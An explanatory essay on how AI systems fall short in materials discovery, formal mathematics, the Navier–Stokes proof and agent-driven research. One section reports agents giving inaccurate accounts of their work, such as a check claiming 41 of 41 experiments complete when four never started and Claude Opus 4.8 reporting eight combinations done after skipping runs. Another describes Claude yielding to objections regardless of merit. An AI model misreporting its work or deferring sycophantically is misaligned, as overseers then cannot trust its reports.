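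Juelsholt refitted the Microsoft team's published diffraction data, starting from the 1972 structure. The new fit was better, and gave a composition of 43% tantalum and 57% chromium among the metal atoms. MatterGen had predicted 33% and 67%, so the sample was closer to the known compound than to the predicted one. Juelsholt also found that the original fit assumed the atoms did not vibrate, a physically impossible assumption that distorted the estimated composition.

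The paper's subtitle overstates the case a little when it says MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset". Nobody had reported the exact two-to-one composition before, and chemists disagree about whether a new ratio within a known series counts as a new material. Juelsholt also concedes that the revised composition could be wrong, because the team had not described its instrument in detail. A new ratio might have been valuable if it had improved the material, but the product's measured resistance to compression was 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known compound.

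Juelsholt found no other known compounds among MatterGen's public predictions, except for some iron-based oxides that its developers had themselves flagged as probably disordered. This one case therefore shows a weakness in the novelty check but not how often the check fails.

Researchers who try to make predicted compounds still encounter this problem. *From Database to Diffractometer*, a conference talk from March 2026, describes attempts to make predicted superconductors, which consistently produced disordered materials instead. A broader survey of predictions from three databases had mixed results, and the failures often involved a competing disordered compound that the stability calculation had left out.

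### Searches that include disorder

Newer generative models add disordered crystals to the search space. *Dis-GEN* (2025) was trained on experimental structures from the ICSD instead of computed ones, and generates crystals in which several elements share a site. *EP-Flow* (2026) gives each site a probability for each possible element, and treats a vacancy as an extra element. For example, a site that holds element A half the time is 50% A and 50% vacancy. This makes the probabilities for each site add up to one and lets the model handle missing atoms in the same way as mixed ones.

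Generating a disordered structure doesn't show whether it is stable or what its properties are. One approach is to fill the mixed sites with whole atoms in many different ways, calculate each arrangement with a machine-learned approximation to DFT, and look at the spread of results. *Virp* (Chen, Petersen and Hippalgaonkar, 2026) used this kind of sampling, and its predicted densities varied by at most 0.03 grams per cubic centimetre. That is encouraging, but density is a fairly easy test because it depends mostly on which atoms are present and how much room they take up. Magnetic and electrical properties can depend much more on which atoms are neighbours.

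Computing time also remains a problem. *Agentic Global Optimization of Site-Disordered Crystalline Materials* notes that some disordered crystals need such large repeating units that even the machine-learned approximations become slow. To predict how a material will behave, researchers also have to find out whether one arrangement of atoms has a clearly lower energy than the rest, in which case the crystal may become ordered, or whether many arrangements have nearly equal energies.

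A 2026 review, *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, concludes that the new models can represent disorder, but that it is still unclear whether they get its statistics right. For example, a model might correctly predict that a site is half magnesium and half nickel but be wrong about how often two nickel atoms sit side by side.

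## Mathematical problems solved as written but not as meant

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. This is a stricter test than comparing a predicted crystal with a diffraction pattern, which doesn't always settle whether the prediction is right. But the computer checks only the steps, so a correct proof may still solve a different problem from the one intended.

### What a proof checker certifies

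Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks each proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow from the axioms or from theorems it has already accepted. When the kernel accepts a proof, mathematicians can rely on the formal statement that was proved. They still have to confirm that this statement is equivalent to what they set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out.

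A small detail can make a formal statement differ from what its writer meant. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose somebody wants to state that subtracting a number and then adding it back changes nothing, and writes (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b. Lean will accept a proof that this is false, because (3 − 5) + 5 equals 5, not 3. The proof is correct, but the statement is a misformalization of the intended fact.

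### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, left hundreds of unsolved problems scattered through his papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia, built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical English and used a built-in verifier to discard the weak ones. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what mathematicians found when they graded the rest:

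| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems that Aletheia attempted | 700 |
| Answers that its verifier passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |

The 137 wrong answers were execution errors. The other 50, nearly four in five of the technically correct answers, were specification gaps. Their mathematics was valid, but Aletheia had interpreted the problem in a way Erdős did not intend, which often made it trivial.

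Most of the misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. For example, the "convolution" of two functions f and g at 6 can mean the sum of f(a)g(b) over pairs with a + b = 6, or over pairs with a × b = 6. Bloom's site has an explanation of its conventions, but nobody had given it to Aletheia. Other problems were missing a condition, which had been left out either in Erdős's own papers or when somebody copied the problem onto the site.

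Feng and colleagues spent the most effort on finding out whether an answer was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem, rather than on checking the mathematics. Nine of the 13 successes had earlier solutions. The other four seemed new, though two answered only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought none of the four was worth a research paper by itself.

AI systems have become far better at mathematics since then, so a new run would probably correct many of the 137 wrong answers. But a newer model would still have to guess any convention missing from the prompt. It might guess the intended reading more often, but somebody would still have to check.

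### Problem 75 and its missing condition

Problem 75 is about graphs, which are sets of points, called vertices, with links between some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give every pair of linked vertices different colours. An independent set is a group of vertices with no links between them.

The problem is to find an infinite graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the next infinity after that of the whole numbers. For every positive ε, any large enough finite piece of the graph, with n vertices, must contain an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices.

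Aletheia combined a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020 with a short calculation. The theorem supplies a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours in total, while a piece with n vertices needs at most log₂(log₂ n) + 3. Vertices of the same colour form an independent set, and the most common colour covers at least an average share of the piece. The piece therefore has an independent set of at least

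n / (log₂(log₂ n) + 3)

vertices. A piece with 65,536 vertices, for example, needs at most 7 colours and has an independent set of at least 9,363. The divisor grows so slowly that the result eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for any ε.

This argument is correct, but the intended problem also requires the whole graph to have only ℵ₁ vertices. Erdős included that condition in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi and in one of his 1995 papers. He left it out of another 1995 paper, and the website had copied that version accurately.

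A different Google model answered a harder version of the problem with a construction that makes the effect of the omission easy to see. The vertices of its graph are the pairs (x, y) from an infinite ordered set with x before y, and every (x, y) is linked to every (y, z). Any n vertices include an independent set, meaning a set with no two vertices linked, of size at least n/4. To prove this, each element that appears in the n vertices is assigned to a left or right box by a coin toss, and only the pairs with their first element in the left box and their second in the right are kept. No two of these pairs are linked, because the element they shared would have to be in both boxes. On average a quarter of the pairs are kept, so some assignment keeps at least n/4 of them.

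That is even larger than problem 75 requires. But to make the chromatic number reach ℵ₁, the construction uses an ordered set with 2^ℵ₁ elements, a bigger infinity than ℵ₁, so the graph has too many vertices. Feng and colleagues learned of the missing condition only when they consulted outside experts. Rechecking both proofs would not have revealed it.

### Problem 124 and its easy answer

Problem 124 had also lost a condition, but its answer was so easy that people noticed sooner. It starts with some whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. List all their powers in order, counting the 1 that each number contributes:

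1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, ...

The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of terms from this list, using each term at most once.

Brown's criterion, a known result, answers the question. If a list starts with 1, and no term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list, each used at most once. In this list, the terms before 16 add up to 26, more than the 15 required. For any term x, the powers of each number d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The condition on the fractions then guarantees that these sums total at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

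Erdős and his co-authors originally asked a harder question, which excludes the 1s and other low powers. Without the 1s, this list would start at 3 and Brown's criterion would no longer apply.

The mathematician Boris Alexeev solved the easy version with Aristotle, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the public collection of Lean statements that Alexeev used, adds that the Lean version also had the opposite fault, an unintended hypothesis. An extra hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, but Aristotle's proof didn't use this one, so it didn't weaken the result.

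### How formal statements go wrong

The collection, which Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors, contains 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. Its maintainers have fixed 291 misformalizations, which they sort by where the error arose. In a translation error, the original text is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version does not match it. In an underspecified problem, the original text is accurate but leaves out something specialists take for granted. In a source error, the original text itself differs from what its author intended.

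| Level | Type of error | Cases fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | Misplaced brackets |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | Forgetting that 3 − 5 = 0 in Lean's natural numbers |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | Dropping a hypothesis that the original includes |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | Not adding "for sufficiently large N" |
| Source | Reporting | 15 | "At most" becoming "exactly" as people repeat the problem |
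| Source | Mathematical | 1 | A missing upper limit in Erdős problem 728 |

Semantic errors can be hard to see even for someone who reads Lean well. One contributor defined polynomials with odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x. Those above its highest power are 0, which is even, so no polynomial could meet the definition.

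Problem 728 is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Both a and b must exceed a small fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n. Setting b equal to n makes the two products identical, so any sufficiently large a works. The corrected version also limits how far a + b can exceed n, which rules out this shortcut.

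Translation errors make up 87% of the total, but errors at the other two levels are probably undercounted. The total includes only errors that somebody found and fixed. A Lean expert can fix a translation error without knowing the field, whereas fixing a source error may require a specialist or a search through old papers. Aletheia's 50 misreadings involved no translation into Lean.

Formalizing a problem can also improve its original statement. Several people's attempts to write Erdős problem 978 in Lean showed that it needed extra conditions, which Bloom's site now includes.

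### Tests, disproofs and human review

The maintainers encourage contributors to accompany each new definition with test lemmas, simple facts that should follow if the definition is right. For the polynomials above, a suitable test would be to try to prove that 1 + x has odd coefficients, which would fail and expose the mistake. Test lemmas and other basic facts about definitions make up 36% of the collection.

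They also run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, on statements throughout the collection, and have it try to prove both the statement and its negation. Both attempts are useful because an error can make a statement either false or trivially true. A missing hypothesis often makes a conjecture false, so the prover finds a counterexample that the author would have excluded. A definition that nothing can satisfy makes any claim about all the objects it defines true. Any claim about all polynomials with odd coefficients would have been true under the faulty definition, because no polynomial satisfied it. People who examined AlphaProof's successes mostly found misformalizations.

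This method relies on open problems being hard. If a prover quickly settles a conjecture that has resisted experts for decades, it is natural to suspect a mistake in the statement. That suspicion has become less reliable in 2026, because AI systems have solved many real open problems. The maintainers inspect every result for an open conjecture by hand. The method also misses an altered statement that is as hard as the original, since the prover cannot settle either.

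People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review each contribution, often with a language model that compares the Lean version with the source. Errors still get through. An audit of 100 statements from an early release, none of them open conjectures, found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven differed slightly but were still at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

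A statement that people wrote and reviewed before anyone had an answer is still better than one the solver writes, because nobody could have shaped the earlier statement to fit the proof. In September 2026, OpenAI used the collection's existing statement of the Navier–Stokes problem as the target for its Lean proof, changing only technical details such as notation.

### The four alternatives in the Navier–Stokes problem

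The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid whose density is constant, which we can set to 1, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f  
∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure and ν is the viscosity, or internal friction. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the second equation keeps the fluid from being compressed. The last term, f, is the external force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller.

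Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth, with no jumps or kinks in its velocity or any of its rates of change, must stay smooth. The alternative is a blowup, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Its official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, allows a solver to prove any one of four statements:

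- A: in infinite space with no external force, every suitable smooth flow stays smooth.
- B: the same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- C: in infinite space, some smooth starting flow and some smooth external force lead to a breakdown.
- D: the same can happen in a flow that repeats periodically.

A and C could both have been true. Only a breakdown without any force would disprove A, and it would also prove C, because zero is a smooth force. But C also allows a breakdown with a nonzero force, which would leave A undecided.

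OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on September 8 that an internal system had proved statements C and D of the problem. In the proof, a smooth force sets a fluid moving from rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and shrinks, and its speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents worked together for 88 hours to find the proof, and another model took 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

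Scientific American described the Clay problem as solved as written, but added that the problem many experts imagine has no external force.

### Why a force can look like a loophole

Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if we choose the force to suit it. We can pick the motion we want, calculate the other terms, and let f be whatever remains. A simpler equation shows why this doesn't make the problem trivial. Suppose a quantity x obeys

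dx/dt = −x + f

and we want x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Then f has to be 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), which also becomes infinite, so we have put the blowup in by hand. If the equation is dx/dt = x² + f instead, the same x works with f = 0, because the equation drives the growth by itself.

Requiring a smooth force rules out blowups that someone puts in by hand. In OpenAI's solution, the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remainder is smooth.

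Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had pioneered this approach. As the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains, they build a flow from infinitely many layers. Each new layer is a small, finely detailed correction in one spot. The existing larger motion amplifies this correction exponentially until, just before the blowup, the correction becomes dominant and can amplify the next layer. By 2023 they had proved a blowup of this kind for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the sum of these forces was rough, so their method did not yet meet the Clay conditions.

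Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI models to make the force smooth for the Euler equations. They announced their result 12 hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI's system drew on drafts the pair kept in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denies that it did.

### A question wider than its usual reading

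OpenAI's system answered the question as posed, not the one many experts meant. The result resembles Aletheia's 50 misreadings in that respect, but it was not trivial, as those answers often were. Even the two mathematicians who had spent years working towards it had not found a smooth force that makes the fluid's motion break down. Fefferman, who wrote the official wording, told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

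Most experts seem to have regarded the force as an unimportant detail, and by leaving it out they excluded the first approach that worked. According to Quanta Magazine, the strategy that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed differed radically from the methods most mathematicians were using. OpenAI kept that approach available by assigning A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. If its researchers had first narrowed the question to what specialists usually meant by it, no group would have worked on C or D.

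Trying every reasonable version of a question is a sensible precaution when somebody can check the answers, and it could also help government staff who ask a language model questions. This is harder when nobody has listed the versions. Fefferman's description listed all four versions, but nobody working from the website's text of problem 75 would have known to try one that limits the number of vertices.

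The experts' narrower reading may not have delayed them much. On November 20, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved a blowup with no external force, again with extensive help from AI. They computed an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this one of the expected paths to the result. The experts were therefore right that this route existed, although they had excluded another good one.

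### A verified theorem with a different written proof

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's Lean proof with the 166-page paper published alongside it and found differences. Without such a comparison, a reader could easily assume that Lean had checked the argument in the paper. In one place, the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the Lean proof establishes a different bound by a different argument.

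They demonstrate the problem with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave ChatGPT-6 a false proof that factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. The user asked the chatbot to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. ChatGPT-6 returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who checked only whether Lean accepted the result would have wrongly concluded that the original argument was sound.

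Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no automatic method can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. The result does not rule out a person or a model translating a particular paper faithfully.

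They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch is no reason to doubt C and D, but it matters to mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the theorem is true, because they cannot assume Lean has checked the steps they are reading.

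### Whether the problem is solved

The Clay Mathematics Institute said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports. According to The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026), mathematicians still disagreed in mid-October, and specialists in fluid dynamics were finding OpenAI's proof hard to read.

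People who considered the forced result a loophole objected to the wording and also had a practical concern. The method depends so heavily on the force that, as Scientific American reported, it was unclear whether anyone could extend the proof to work without it. The November proof takes another route, which makes that concern much less important. It also shows that a fluid can break down with no outside push, which answers the question many experts had in mind. When Alpöge and Buckmaster posted the proof, they had not yet released a numerical data file that one of its steps uses.

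According to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, the institute will not assess a solution for the prize until at least two years after a recognized outlet has published it, and mathematicians must also have generally accepted it. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the money. On December 4 the institute issued a further statement, which a Greek website published in translation as *Ενημέρωση για τα Προβλήματα της Χιλιετίας*. The statement still refers to "claims" that the Navier–Stokes problem has been solved, and it makes recognition depend on both correctness and wide acceptance that comes from understanding. Under the problem's official wording, the institute has no reason to reject a proof for using a smooth force, because a solver has to establish only one of the four statements.

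## Experiments on AI research agents that do not look beyond the question

The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem had a written statement to prove, whereas a scientist studying something unknown must keep deciding what to measure next. AI agents now make many of these decisions. In November 2026, Cang tested whether two of them would measure in a region where their current equations predicted nothing unusual. Both could measure anywhere but often missed the region that mattered.

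### A peak outside the starting data

Cang's agents had to find the equation behind an invented system. They could set three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and measure the output y. The true equation was

y = 10x₁/(5 + x₁) × [1/(1 + x₂/2) + 0.279 exp(−(x₂ − c)²/(2S²))] + noise

with S about 0.149. The output rises and levels off as x₁ increases, falls smoothly as x₂ increases, and does not depend on x₃. The exponential term adds a narrow peak centred at x₂ = c. If c is 5 and x₁ is 40, for example, the smooth part of the equation gives about 2.5 at the centre, and the peak raises this to 5.0. That rise is 31 times the standard deviation of the measurement noise, or 31σ. But the peak region covers only 7% of the range of x₂, and outside it the peak adds less than 2σ.

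Each trial started with measurements at four settings, all outside the peak region, and then ran for 12 rounds. In each round the agent saw all the data so far and its best earlier equations, proposed up to three new equations, and chose two more settings to measure. A program fitted the equations to the data. The instructions gave only the input ranges, the noise level and the goal of finding the equation.

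Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol each ran 32 trials, with the peak in a different place each time. A trial counted as solved if the agent's top-ranked equation predicted 4,096 new points with an error about the size of the noise. Even a perfect smooth curve without the peak has an error about four times as large, so an agent could not pass without finding the peak.

### Why the best equations led away from it

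The program ranked equations by the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = χ² + k ln N

Here χ² is the sum of the squared errors in units of noise, k is the number of adjustable parameters, and N is the number of measurements. A lower score is better. A peak needs three extra parameters, for its height, centre and width. With 32 measurements, ln N is about 3.5, so the three parameters add about 10.4 to the score. If no measurement lies in the peak region, these parameters barely improve the fit, and even the true equation will normally rank below a smooth curve. A single measurement 10σ from the smooth curve adds 100 to that curve's χ², which is enough to reverse the ranking.

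Two rules that are reasonable separately combined to direct the agents' measurements to the peak only rarely. The first penalized extra parameters, since otherwise an agent could put an imaginary peak in every gap. The second was to measure where the leading equations disagreed most, because the result should rule some of them out. But the leading equations were smooth curves that agreed across the gap containing the peak. They disagreed most near x₂ = 0, where the true smooth curve is about twelve times as steep as at x₂ = 5, so small differences in the fitted parameters had the largest effect there. Before the agents reached the peak, the top three equations disagreed most inside the peak region in only 0.8% of Sonnet's rounds and 2% of GPT's.

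In principle this can go on forever, as Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, prove with an example of two experiments. A theory contains one unknown number, θ, which is the average result of experiment A. According to the theory, the average result of experiment B is zero. If v is the remaining uncertainty about θ, expressed as a variance, the information that experiment A should provide about θ is

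½ ln(1 + v/σ²)

This is positive no matter how many times the scientist has already run experiment A. Experiment B provides no information about θ, so a scientist who always picks the more informative experiment will never run B and will never find out whether its true average differs from zero.

Choosing measurements this way does much less harm when the right equation is among the candidates. Suppose y = x², and a scientist measures only at x = 3. Fitting y = βx² gives β = 1, which is correct everywhere, but fitting the straight line y = βx gives β = 3, which predicts 3 at x = 1, where the true value is 1. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) found in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* that the resulting error grows as the candidate equations get further from the truth. For the linear models they studied, the most informative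 sequence of measurements does not depend on the results, so a surprising result would not change where the scientist measures next.

### How often the agents reached the peak

Cang compared the agents with two search methods that don't fit equations. They were random sampling of x₂ and interval bisection, which repeatedly measures at the midpoint of the widest gap between measured values of x₂.

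| Search | Trials with a measurement in the peak region | Trials solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 (59%) | 7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 (3%) | 0 |
| Random sampling | 82% expected | not applicable |
| Interval bisection | 32 of 32 | not applicable |

The figure for random sampling is the chance that at least one of 24 measurements lands in the region when each has a 7% chance of doing so, which is 1 − 0.93²⁴, or about 0.82. Bisection succeeds because once every gap between measurements is narrower than 0.7, at least one measurement must fall inside a region 0.7 wide.

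GPT tended to measure where its top equations disagreed most. At the settings it chose, their disagreement was typically 92% of the maximum across all settings, compared with 48% for Sonnet. But even GPT's maximum disagreement had a median of only 0.68σ, less than the noise in a single measurement, so it used most of its measurements trying to separate nearly identical curves.

Both agents also preferred whole numbers, which made up 78% of Sonnet's choices of x₂ and 84% of GPT's. In nine trials the peak region lay entirely between two whole numbers, and neither agent reached it in any of them. Sonnet reached the peak region in 19 of the other 23 trials (83%), about as often as random sampling would. Its whole shortfall against random sampling therefore comes from those nine trials, and its preference for whole numbers may explain more of that shortfall than model disagreement does. Disagreement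 could still have hurt its results, because measuring at every whole number from 0 to 10 would have reached all 23 of the other peaks with 11 of its 24 measurements.

Cang's explanation fits GPT better. GPT took 70% of its measurements at x₂ = 0 or x₂ = 2, near where its equations disagreed. It also proposed fewer equations, about 23 per trial to Sonnet's 39, and 17% of its proposals were unusable because they had no adjustable parameters. Cang did not run trials that changed how an agent chose its measurements, so comparing the two models can't show how much each behavior mattered.

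### What happened after an agent reached the peak

Reaching the peak region was necessary for solving a trial but often not enough. Cang ran 32 more trials with Sonnet, for a total of 64. Sonnet reached the region in 32 of the 64 and solved 11.

Sonnet did better when the signal was stronger. In 19 trials it took a measurement where the peak rose at least 10σ above the smooth curve, and in 16 of these its top-ranked equation then gained a peak. Sonnet solved only two of the other 13 trials, where the signal was weaker, usually because the measurement was near the edge of the region or x₁ was low.

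Sonnet also did better when a strong signal appeared early. It solved 9 of the 11 trials in which one appeared by round 9, but none of the 8 in which it appeared later. One measured position cannot determine a peak's height, centre and width, and Sonnet solved none of the 17 trials in which it measured at only one position inside the region. It solved 1 of 5 with two positions and all 10 with three or more. The figures for measured positions probably overstate the value of the extra measurements, because an agent that has already recognized a peak is more likely to keep measuring there. The effect of timing is better evidence that Sonnet needed rounds for follow-up.

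Cang concludes that the agents were better at revising equations than at choosing where to look. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) had agents work out cause and effect in simulated systems with scrambled variable names. It similarly found that these agents had more trouble designing a series of experiments than interpreting evidence.

### When disagreement is a good guide

Other experiments suggest that taking measurements where models disagree often works better than ignoring the disagreement. Ma and colleagues tested several methods on 400 simulated systems, each with a mechanism that the starting theory might lack. Measuring where models disagreed recovered the right mechanism in 57.75% of cases, compared with 47% for spreading measurements evenly. In *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), prediction error after 15 observations was about a third as large with actively chosen measurements as with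 random ones, with the same Bayesian criterion ranking the models. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) also recovered more laws with fewer measurements by choosing measurements that would distinguish between its hypotheses.

The difference probably arises because a force or a delay that a theory leaves out usually affects the results across much of the range, so measurements taken for another reason can still reveal it, whereas Cang's peak had almost no effect outside its own 7%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about narrow, isolated features but only weak evidence about research in general. It also used a single synthetic system, and the agents had no calculator and could not run code, which would have let them quickly list the gaps in their measurements.

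Cang recommends spacing early measurements widely and then concentrating on anything unexpected. Ma and colleagues' method proposes a change to the theory together with an experiment to test whether the change is needed, and it recovered 89.5% of the mechanisms. When they left the true mechanism off its list of possible changes, the method could not invent it, but it flagged the list as insufficient in 88% of cases and wrongly endorsed a model in 5.5%.

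Comparing an elaborate search with a simple one is a useful check. In Cang's test, the bisection baseline had an unfair advantage because it knew which of the three inputs mattered. Random sampling was a fairer baseline because it needed no such knowledge. A random setting has a 7% chance of landing in the region however many other inputs there are. Both agents still did worse than random sampling. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, used a similar check on agents that design algorithms by forming hypotheses, testing them and revising. Seven of ten versions failed to beat a simple rule for allocating samples from the same language model, and the most elaborate version did worse than blind sampling at seven to eight times the cost.

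The check is easiest in a test where somebody knows the hidden answer. In real research nobody knows that answer, so this kind of comparison can show only that an agent explored less. Estimating what it missed takes other methods.

### Agents that checked their work against their own list

Cang's agents explored too little of a broad task. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed tasks, and the agents often narrowed them. For the study, scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, each proposed a follow-up to one or more of their own papers and listed the conditions it had to meet. Nine AI agents then attempted 15 of these follow-ups, with every condition stated in their instructions.

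None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity checks, most often because the paper did not match its code. A single failed item was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6-Astra, the best agent, passed 98% of the integrity items and 84% of the others, but it was also the judge.

To find out why the agents fell short, the researchers read the records of 64 attempts. In 58 of them, the agent treated a limited check as evidence that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement and reported this instead of fixing it. In 21, it replaced the required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower aim.

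A completeness check cannot find experiments missing from the list it uses. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the script that launched its experiments left out one of the settings. Claude then wrote a program to check whether every experiment had finished, but took the list of experiments from the script instead of the plan. The program reported that 41 of 41 were complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

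In a quantum computing project, a scientist asked Claude Opus 4.8 to run its method on four test problems, using each of two hardware layouts. Its final check covered only one layout but reported that all eight combinations were complete. The agent had skipped the runs for two of the unchecked combinations, arguing, perhaps soundly, that the results would match ones it already had.

These began as execution errors, because the instructions included the missing work. The agents then created a specification gap by checking their work against a shorter version of the task. Comparing the work with the original plan would have exposed the gap. Extra time did not seem to help. The researchers restarted each agent up to five times to review its work, but an agent's longer runs were no more likely to meet the conditions than its shorter ones.

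The researchers also tested whether the scientists' own lists were complete by comparing them with criticisms that scientists wrote after reading some of the AI papers. The lists covered all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal and 94% of the 133 major weaknesses, but only 75% of the 73 comments on scientific quality and impact. Some of those comments are hard to turn into a checklist item. One scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method. The list included an item on motivation, but the automated judge passed the paper because it contained the right comparisons.

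### A physicist's questions and an AI's answers

Involving a person helps only with the things that person thinks of. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (Young, 2026) describes how Young, a physicist at the SLAC laboratory, designed a particle detector in conversation with Anthropic's Claude. The detector would be for a proposed electron–positron collider near Geneva. Claude first proposed a complete design without guidance, and Young then questioned it part by part.

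Six major design choices changed, several after a single question. Claude had picked a liquid-filled instrument to measure the energy of electrons and photons. Young asked how thick its cryostat was, the insulated vessel that keeps the liquid cold. Particles lose energy in the vessel's walls, which cancels the liquid's advantage in precision, so crystals replaced the liquid. When Young asked whether the large magnet was worth its cost, Claude moved it inside another instrument, which cut the price to roughly a quarter.

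Claude often had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it until somebody asked about it. When Young asked why electrons spread out so little in argon gas, Claude explained the role of the magnetic field but left out a well-known effect in which argon barely scatters electrons of a certain energy. Once Young named the effect, Claude explained it correctly.

Young worries most about the questions nobody asked. Claude rarely raised concerns of its own, so the parts of the design that Young did not challenge went unexamined. Claude also tended to share Young's blind spots, while a second physicist would have brought different experience and different blind spots. When Young did object, Claude almost always gave way, and it would probably have done so even if the objection was mistaken, so its agreement was poor evidence that Young was right.

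This is one physicist's account of one collaboration, with an older model that could not search the web. It can't show what the physicist and the model both missed. An outside expert would have to examine the final design to find such omissions, and nobody had yet simulated its performance. The account is better evidence for the narrower point that a good question can change a design when the model already knows the answer.

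### Naming the choices a request leaves open

An AI system could compensate for an incomplete question by pointing out what the question leaves open. Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, tested this on requests for code to analyse particle collisions. One request was to discard events containing "b-tagged jets", sprays of particles that probably came from a bottom quark. The request did not specify whether this meant any such jet or only jets that had passed an earlier selection, and either reading produces code that runs.

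Six open language models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, read one request ten times each and could report up to three ambiguities per reading. They made 172 reports, which the researchers classified with help from ChatGPT:

- 38 were useful, because they asked a clear question about a choice that the request really left open.
- 79 were partly useful, for example because the question was badly put or the request already answered it.
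- 55 missed the point.

The two largest models produced 30 of the 38 useful reports. In a later test of seven requests with another model, only 47 of 208 reports concerned choices that were still open, while 143 concerned things the request had already settled. Without the limit of three, in nine of ten readings of one request, that model raised the question of which jets to count. With the limit, the question appeared in only one of its 29 reports. Part of the difficulty was therefore judging which open choices mattered.

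Unnoticed choices changed the results. One request gave a mass range for a plot, and in nine of ten runs a 14-billion-parameter model also used the range to discard events. Those nine runs kept 1,205 events, and the tenth kept 1,777. A 32-billion-parameter model discarded events this way in all ten runs. After the researchers rewrote the request, the larger model stopped making this error and two others. Discarding events outside the range no longer counted as an error because the researchers now asked for it, so the improvement was smaller than it looks. But the rewrite also stopped the code from using the most energetic jet instead of the closest one, a real mistake that had occurred in eight of ten runs.

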